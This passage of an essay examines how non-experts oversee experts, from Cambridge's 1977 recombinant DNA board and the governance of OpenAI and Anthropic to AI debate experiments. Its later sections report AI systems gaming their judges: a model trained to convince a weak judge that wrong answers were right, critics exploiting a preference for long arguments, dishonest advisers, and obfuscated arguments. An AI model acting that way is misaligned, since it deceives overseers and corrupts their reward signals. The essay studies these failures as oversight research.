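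The EK-2 rule was the most important condition. Hayes said the board had borrowed it from a University of Michigan study. He explained in Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* that members thought the NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories and wanted one more precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

This was sensible, because a second barrier helps even when nobody knows how dangerous the organism is. Suppose bacteria escape from a laboratory once in 20 years, and a weakened strain would establish itself outside after one escape in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they will happen together about once in 20,000 years. These figures are invented, but a resident could follow the reasoning and ask a microbiologist for better ones.

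### Was it too strict?

Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and supported the research, had only one reservation about the report. He thought the board's P3 precautions would be safe enough for P4 experiments, and he doubted that any other site with NIH funding had to use EK-2 bacteria in this way. The Time article *Doomsday* called the new standards "only slightly more strict" than the national ones.

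The city's restrictions were strict enough to annoy some scientists. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the city had forbidden work that was legal under the NIH rules. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard biologists looked for laboratory space elsewhere, and Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, in New York, because of the controversy. But Harvard's P3 laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977 even without the restrictions, so the city was not responsible for all of the delay.

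Some scientists objected to having such a board at all. Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH's advisory committee and directed a research institute owned by a drug company, feared "brush fires" if communities helped to decide on biological hazards, because non-scientists would then question other research too. His worry was reasonable in a city with Vellucci as mayor, but the board was much more careful than Vellucci.

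The hazards proved smaller than many people had feared. Scientists tested some of the worrying experiments in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, with reassuring results, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines. According to the zoologist Matthew Cobb in the Distillations programme, Harvard's laboratory no longer needed such high security by the time it was ready, and the university turned it into offices. Cambridge Day found no known public health crisis linked to the research in the 50 years since the hearings.

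The board's conditions probably prevented little or no illness, but nobody could have shown that in January 1977, and the conditions let most of the work continue. Health monitoring was also a way to find out whether the board was wrong. A permanent ban would have been much harder to defend.

The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard at the time, made a better criticism when he told The Harvard Crimson that almost all the discussion was about accidents and that people ignored deliberate misuse. The board's instructions help explain this, since Sullivan had asked about laboratory safety. Whoever writes the question can limit what a citizens' board considers as easily as what an FDA committee considers.

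### Krimsky's verdict, and the committee that lapsed

Krimsky thought the board had shown that citizens could understand a complex technical debate and reach a sensible decision. But he was judging his own work, and Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had campaigned on the issue. Praise from opposite sides of the debate is more convincing. Both Meselson and George Wald, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who still wanted the research stopped, admired the board's work.

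Park and Thacher, who belonged to the same group, were more cautious than Krimsky about the lessons. They thought the board had succeeded partly because dissenting scientists and technicians were available to challenge Harvard and MIT, and because Sullivan chose good members, which another city manager might not have done.

Maintaining the oversight was harder than starting it. Scheffler found that by the spring of 1979 the new biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could not enforce anything. The council had also accidentally repealed the 1977 rules in 1978. The mistake was discovered in 1980, when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory in the city. Biogen wanted clear rules before spending millions of dollars on a building, so it helped revive and revise the ordinance.

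Some later accounts credit the ordinance with the city's biotechnology boom. It probably helped, because companies knew what the rules were while neighbouring towns were still debating theirs. But Biogen's internal papers show that its scientists mainly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. The politics had also changed by 1982. Before one vote that year, Vellucci privately told the head of another company that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the firm, with its jobs and taxes, in Cambridge. Depending on an industry's taxes gives a city a reason to regulate it less strictly.

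The committee still exists, and the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) still requires "strict conformity" with the NIH guidelines, including any later amendments. The city therefore doesn't have to review the science again each time the national experts revise the guidelines, but if they relax one too far, the matching local requirement becomes too lax as well.

### Could a citizens' board oversee AI?

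Luis Campos, a historian of science, has compared the Cambridge hearings with present arguments over AI. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he says that people make sense of new technologies in familiar ways, by weighing their prospects and risks. A board examining a frontier model would lack several things that the Cambridge board had, though Campos may be right about public debate.

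The Cambridge board's witnesses could disagree in public because they mostly knew the same science. King could describe conditions in his own laboratory, where he said people got sick. Some colleagues stopped greeting him for years, but he kept his job. AI researchers also disagree openly about the dangers, so a board could easily find opposing witnesses. But if the dispute depended on a developer's unpublished tests, only one side would have seen the evidence. Cross-examination might show that the company's witness was evasive, but not what the tests had found. The Cambridge board never had to verify secret results, whereas an AI board would need testers or auditors with access to the model before its members could start on the part that citizens do well.

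A city would also have less power over AI developers. When Ackermann argued against a ban, she said that scientists would only move their work to "basements in Belmont", a nearby town. Some did go elsewhere, but many wanted to stay near their universities, which gave Cambridge some leverage. An AI developer can train a model in another state or country and offer it to Cambridge residents over the internet, so the city could not protect them by refusing permission for a local data centre. A board with comparable power would have to act for one or more national governments.

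Recent public discussions of AI have mostly lacked such power. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected residents over three weekends to discuss AI. Random selection addresses Park and Thacher's worry about who picks the members. But the panel could only advise, and negotiators had already agreed on the European Union's AI Act in December 2023. Cambridge held a town hall meeting on AI in 2025, but participants had no decision to make about a particular model.

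A citizens' board could still be useful if it had a decision to influence and independently checked evidence. It could decide how much risk to accept from a model, or whether a developer must add a precaution while the experts disagree. Sullivan's letter would be a good starting point for choosing members, since he excluded people with a stake in the answer and included a doctor who understood infections. He could have appointed much the same board for a question about AI and biological weapons.

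## Boards of directors over AI laboratories

Company directors can see a developer's unpublished tests and stop a release, while a citizens' board on AI would struggle to do either. Directors choose and can dismiss the chief executive. They have a legal right to inspect the company's records, and they can question staff and hire advisers. The company needs their approval to merge, issue new shares or sell most of its business. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must also try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention.

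Most directors have other jobs, meet only a few times a year, and usually work from papers that managers have written. A right to inspect documents is of little use to directors who don't know the documents exist, a problem senators had with the CIA's interrogation tapes.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit organisation that controlled a company with outside investors. The directors had a legal duty to the non-profit's mission of ensuring that AI more capable than people at most valuable work would benefit humanity. They had no duty to maximise profits, and OpenAI had warned investors that they might never see a return. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

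Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, which left six:

| Director | Background | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Lost his job and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president, a software engineer | Lost the chair, then resigned |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist, a leading AI researcher | Voted for it, then changed sides |
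| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora, former chief technology officer of Facebook | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur who had worked in robotics | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | Researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University | Voted for it |

Several of them later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit mission. The case came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. According to Robertson and Lopatto in The Verge, Toner testified that she had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". She had also said in a 2024 podcast that Altman hid his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund from the directors and misinformed them about safety procedures.

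In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told the board a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Checking Altman's claim required Toner to doubt it but not to understand the changes.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. At their request, he put his concerns into a 52-page document, Calcalist reported. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

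Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) points out that Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Both Murati and Sutskever had since founded rival AI companies, but Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he could lose a lot if his evidence damaged it. Much of his evidence was secondhand, which is a greater weakness. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had relied heavily on Murati and had since learned to treat secondhand reports as a reason to investigate further.

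### The reversal

On Friday 17 November 2023 the four directors dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Investors pressed for his return over the weekend, and on Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

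Sutskever signed the letter too. According to Republic World, he feared the company would collapse and voted to reinstate Altman. On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only D'Angelo, of the four directors, kept his seat.

Lack of technical knowledge explains very little of this. Sutskever knew as much about AI as almost anyone, and D'Angelo was a computer scientist. The dispute was also about Altman's honesty, which is not a technical question. A later independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

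Lack of information better explains the board's slowness. Directors who learn of their company's most important product from Twitter cannot oversee its release. Sutskever took about a year to collect his evidence, and he did so as a senior employee, not by using a director's right to inspect documents. By November, however, there was enough evidence to persuade four of the six directors to act.

OpenAI's staff and investors were then the ones who lacked information. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, and he called the dismissal "amateur city". The directors were asking people to accept a serious accusation that they could not check. The directors may have withheld details to protect their sources or avoid a lawsuit. But one documented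 example, such as the two changes that the safety panel had not approved, would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

The reversal itself came from the board's lack of power over people who could leave. Suppose the directors thought that OpenAI would do 100 units of good under Altman and 130 under a more honest successor. If a share s of the staff left, and the good fell in proportion, the successor would be the better choice only while

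130 × (1 − s) > 100,

or while less than about 23% of the staff left. More than 90% had signed the letter. If only a third of those had meant it, the figure would have fallen to about 91, and the directors would have done better to take Altman back. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, because employees could keep their colleagues, their work and probably much of their pay.

The directors had the formal authority to hold out, and a board with a duty to humanity might even accept the ruin of its company. According to press reports at the time, Toner told OpenAI's executives that this could be consistent with the mission. But the staff would have continued the work at Microsoft, whose directors had no such duty, so holding out would have moved it beyond the board's oversight.

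The directors also misjudged their employees. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, and that the board was inexperienced and had rushed the decision. A director with less knowledge of AI and more experience of removing chief executives might have talked to Microsoft and senior staff beforehand and prepared a fuller explanation. This would have improved the board's chances, though it might not have been enough.

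### Expert directors at banks

OpenAI is a single, unusual case. Banks provide more evidence on whether directors should be experts, because bank directors also oversee specialists whose products they may not understand, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 exposed many of their mistakes.

In German companies, a separate supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) studied the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks. They scored each member's education, management experience and financial experience, then compared each board's scores with its bank's losses in the crisis. The boards of state-owned banks included many politicians and were much less experienced than those of private banks. Banks with less financial experience on their boards tended to lose more.

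Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found what looks like the opposite in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, a study of American bank holding companies before and during the crisis. Among large banks, those with more independent directors who had a background in finance took more risk before the crisis, judging by both their balance sheets and their share prices. These banks did slightly better than others before the crisis and considerably worse during it.

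Both findings can be true if expert directors are good at spotting bad investments but judge them on behalf of shareholders. Imagine two investments:

- Investment A has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 300. Shareholders can lose only 100, because the bank then fails and its creditors or taxpayers cover the rest. Shareholders gain 4.5 on average, while everyone together loses 5.5.
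- Investment B has an 85% chance of earning 10 and a 15% chance of losing 100, all of it the shareholders' money. They lose 6.5 on average.

Expert directors who serve shareholders accept A and reject B. Lay directors who trust their managers may accept both, so experts would reduce losses at their bank. Lay directors who refuse whatever they don't understand would reject both, so experts would increase the risk at theirs. Some of the German boards may have trusted their managers, while the less expert American boards may have been more cautious.

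Neither study tested this explanation, and both show correlations that could have other causes. A bank that plans to take more risk may recruit directors who understand complicated investments. German state-owned banks differed from private ones in more than their boards. With only 29 banks, the effect of inexperience is hard to separate from that of state ownership.

An AI developer can face a choice like investment A, because it would earn the profits from a dangerous model while other people would suffer much of the harm from a disaster. An expert director would understand the danger better than a lay one, but might still approve the model's release if the company was likely to gain. Whose interests directors serve and their financial stakes therefore matter as well as their expertise.

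### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation can appoint and remove all the company's directors, under an agreement with California's attorney general.

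The agreement also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported in September that Altman had left the committee and that it would gain the power to delay launches.

The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Peters listed the other members in 2024 as D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's AI testing centre, joined them in September 2026. He was also one of the first trustees of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. The committee therefore has considerable technical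 knowledge, and unlike Sutskever, who was an OpenAI employee, Kolter and Christiano do not work for the company.

The committee's access to information is harder to judge. Under the 2024 arrangement, company leaders brief it on the safety tests for major releases. An internal group assesses each model, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. If the committee hears mainly from the people whose decision it is reviewing, it could be as badly informed as the board was in 2023, although Kolter and Christiano would at least know which tests to ask about.

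Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board meetings without a vote, which gives them some distance. But the foundation itself would lose money if a delay reduced the value of its 26% stake.

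In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter described the committee's responsibilities but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality can help members speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether a committee has never needed to use its veto or is afraid to use it.

A board may find it easier to halt one release than to dismiss a popular chief executive, since few engineers would resign over a month of extra testing. But a long halt, or several in a row, could send staff and investors to a rival, and nothing in the new agreement prevents that.

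### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that became publicly traded in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, describes how the company divides control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the trust's stock nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits.

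The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four in October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chairman, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
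- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who has advised the government on defence technology

These are capable people, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, therefore describes the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The criticism is fair if trustees have to judge whether a model is dangerous. But if their main job is to choose directors who will ask hard questions and resist pressure for profits, Bernanke's experience running a central bank may be as useful as a degree in computer science.

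The trust's main power is choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Most of their known actions have been appointments, such as that of Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. They also advise Anthropic and contribute a commentary to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

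A group entitled to choose most of a board's directors can lose its majority if some of its seats are empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, with the trust's fourth seat vacant. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided any vote in which the directors split according to who elected them. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

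According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or helped to run large organisations, and Narasimhan is a physician used to judging drug trials. Neither is an AI researcher, so they are closer to lay overseers than Kolter and Christiano are.

Before releasing a model, Anthropic examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the case for release relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar dangers. This is a sensible place for a veto, because a non-expert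 can recognise the excuse that "our rivals would do it anyway". But Amodei and his officer apparently write the report, so they have some influence over whether it relies on that argument. For other releases, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board.

### Who watches the trustees?

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the company's January 2026 announcement that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had been appointed. He left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the doubt and have few drawbacks.

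According to Sharma, outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout any lawsuit. KSL put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. If two-thirds of that were in the relevant shares, a 10% holding would be worth about $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the terms, but a lawsuit would probably be about their own conduct.

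Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This resembles what happened at OpenAI, except that Anthropic's employees would not have to threaten to leave. This power could be useful if trustees made a serious mistake, since employees know much more about the models. But employees own shares, and in a dispute over a costly delay they might side with the founders for the same reasons that OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. Mowshowitz expects the trust to become much more powerful once enough founders have left.

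Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its available funds at $131 billion. If a delay cost a fifth of one quarter's revenue, the company would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of its available funds. Anthropic could afford this, but it has also promised to spend far more than those funds on computing power.

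The fear of falling behind may be harder to overcome. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Directors who believe this will be reluctant to stop a release over an ambiguous test result. They could make that decision easier by agreeing in advance which results would require a delay and having the company's outside auditor report those results to them directly.

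## Experiments in which non-experts judge between experts

If an AI company's outside auditor contradicts its managers, the directors have to decide which experts to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) traces this problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. A novice can't check two experts against her own views on the subject, because she has none that she trusts. Goldman considers five other kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

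### What a novice can use

A novice cannot check many of the technical premises in an expert's argument, but she may still learn something from how two experts answer each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that a witness was coached well.

A non-expert could also count how many other experts take each side. This helps only if they formed their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If she starts with even odds, his endorsement should make her 80% confident. A second expert who is just as reliable and works independently should raise this to 94%. If the others are instead disciples who repeat whatever the first expert thinks, she should stay at 80%,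 however many there are. This is Goldman's principle, and Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that it is not true in general, since disciples may, for example, have had good reasons for choosing that expert. Even so, a letter from 500 employees of one AI company is probably much weaker evidence than 500 independent opinions.

Credentials are also a form of agreement, since a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge and methods. They help expose impostors, but both sides in disputes over AI usually have them.

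An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may have mainly sponsored studies of their more promising drugs. Laypeople find it harder to notice a bias that an entire field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to win funding.

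Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because a technical claim can become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore recognise an expert by a series of correct predictions without learning how the expert made them. The public archive of employment forecasts in Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would let laypeople judge forecasters this way. But novices seldom have access to such records when they need them, and nobody has a record of predicting kinds of AI disaster that have never happened.

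### Rivals with facts to reveal

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a decision maker can rely on people who want to influence her. They assumed that these people can hide facts but not fake them.

Suppose a minister must decide whether a company may release a model. Four tests of the model scored +3, +2, −4 and −3, where positive scores support release and negative scores oppose it. The total is −2, so she ought to refuse. She believes whatever anyone proves to her and doesn't think to ask what they left out. If she hears only from the developer, it shows her the +3 and the +2, and she approves the release. If she also hears from a critic who has the same results and wants her to refuse, the critic shows her the −4 and the −3. She then adds up all four scores and refuses.

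Each result helps one side or the other, so one side always has a reason to reveal it. The minister only has to understand what each result means once she sees it. She doesn't need to know how many tests there were, what either side wants or how the model works.

A better-informed minister could manage without the critic. If she knew there had been four tests and the worst possible score was −5, she could assume −5 for any result the developer withheld. The developer would then do better to show her even the −4. But lay overseers often don't know what to ask for.

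Competition stops working if both parties want the same thing. Two rival developers that both oppose strict liability may each keep quiet about a result that supports it. Competition also fails if the minister can't verify the facts, because the developer can then invent a +9 and the critic a −9. She would need other reasons to believe a speaker, such as the penalties for lying that Lupia and McCubbins discuss. And if only the developer has the test results, which is common with frontier AI, the critic can't reveal the −4.

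### Judges who could not read the story

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman, doubting that laypeople who try to choose between experts will reliably end up with better justified beliefs. AI researchers have since run experiments that bear on this question, though for different reasons. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who knew less than the debaters could still reward the honest one.

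*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people in all the roles. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and defended different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who was told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

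Judges chose correctly in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser. The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Advisers defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest one. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence, as the critic produces the −4 in the minister's case.

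When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage (78% against 80%). GPT-4 repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used better AI debaters and similar stories. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% with two AI debaters.

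Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges reached more correct verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive, but fewer when a single adviser was more persuasive. If people respond in the same way, an overseer should worry more about hearing one skilled lobbyist alone than about hearing two on opposite sides.

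However, the single adviser is a weak comparison. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how researchers instruct the adviser to be wrong half the time, and notes later criticism of this baseline. A real adviser might be right 90% of the time, and a judge who always believed that adviser would do better than the judges in either experiment. So the 74% and 78% measure how accurately people judge with an adviser they have no reason to trust, not with a good one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that the right measure for AI training is how strongly a method rewards telling the truth, not how accurate the judges are. But accuracy still matters to an overseer who has one decision to make.

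### Lacking information and lacking skill

The judges in these experiments could read as well as the debaters and lacked only the text, so a genuine quotation gave them part of what they were missing. An overseer of AI often lacks skill. She could read a developer's whole safety report and still not know whether its statistics were sound. A critic may tell her that the sample was too small, but if the developer denies it, she needs some of the skill she lacks to decide who is right.

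In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Kenton's team found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could already see all the relevant information.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate does help in such cases. A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. For instance, a critic might supply an input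 that makes a program fail, and a judge that could not have written the program may still be able to work through that one case.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models. But the result fits the reading experiments, because in both a judge does well when the critic can point to something the judge can check. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a busy overseer might get most of the benefit from one good independent critique.

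An expert who deals with the same judge many times can also learn what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without one, and stayed near the peak. However, in early trials the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although some useful detail was lost.

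### Judges with opinions of their own

The stories were fictional, so judges had no views about them beforehand. Two later experiments used real topics. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while hearing one adviser slightly lowered it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell most among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

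For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

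| Experiment | Accuracy without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

In all four experiments, judges who read a debate were right about nine or ten percentage points more often than judges who heard one adviser. Their accuracy varied much more between experiments than this gap did. In the 2026 experiment they were right less than 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the debaters were far more capable than those of 2024. The 2026 debaters had no story to quote from, and the judges were ordinary volunteers reading short arguments. Khan and colleagues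 had trained and tested 30 people and kept the best 21 as judges.

Carro and colleagues also combined the separate verdicts of judges in small groups, giving more weight to confident members. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When judges instead discussed the debate with one another, the discussion did not make them more accurate. Canen and Iaryczower found that discussion did make FDA committees more accurate. The difference may be that members of an FDA committee know different things, while these judges had all read the same few hundred words, so they had little to teach each other.

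Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges, which matters to any legislator who plans to have a chatbot assess the experts. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate can in principle go much deeper than these short exchanges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, the change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

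Debate works only if the critic can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often prevent this. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, an enormous number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors. He picks a number X and argues that no factors lie below X and none lie above it. One of these statements must be false, but his honest opponent can't tell which, because if she always could, she would be able to find the factors. She can only reply that his argument contains a mistake somewhere, and he can say the same about hers.

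A judge would probably see through this trick, but Barnes and Christiano's debaters built similar arguments about physics problems, and those arguments looked much like honest ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. The other 98% of the time, she sees 20 correct steps, as she would if the argument were sound. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

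The solution that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changes what the critic has to do:

1. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

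The estimator no longer has to locate the flaw. If the argument looks doubtful, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the steps, and the prover then has to show that one of those estimates is wrong. If neither side can tell where the flaw is, the prover can't do this, and the argument fails.

The method also rejects some true arguments. Imagine a proof with 100 independent steps, all of them necessary. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If the estimator assigns each step 99% instead, the conclusion drops to about 37%, and hardly anyone could tell which estimate was better. The method therefore needs arguments that survive small changes in the estimates, such as a safety claim that rests on several separate tests and would still hold if one of them were flawed. Relying on such arguments seems a good rule for lay overseers even if they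 never use the full procedure.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. Three of them later found and corrected an error in the original proof, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

It is less clear whether the method works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator and found that neither learned to behave as the theory requires. They blame the training process, not just the size of the models. But their models had only a billion parameters, and some could not reliably state a probability, so the failure is weak evidence about frontier models.

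People can also get the last, simple question wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that some earlier proofs about debate treat human judgements as correct by definition. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major unsolved problem for debate.

### How politics differs from the laboratory

The experiments mostly test Goldman's first kind of evidence, the experts' arguments. Judges didn't know the debaters' credentials or past record, and the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. A minister can find out who pays an expert and whether the expert's earlier forecasts came true, so in this respect she may do better than the judges did.

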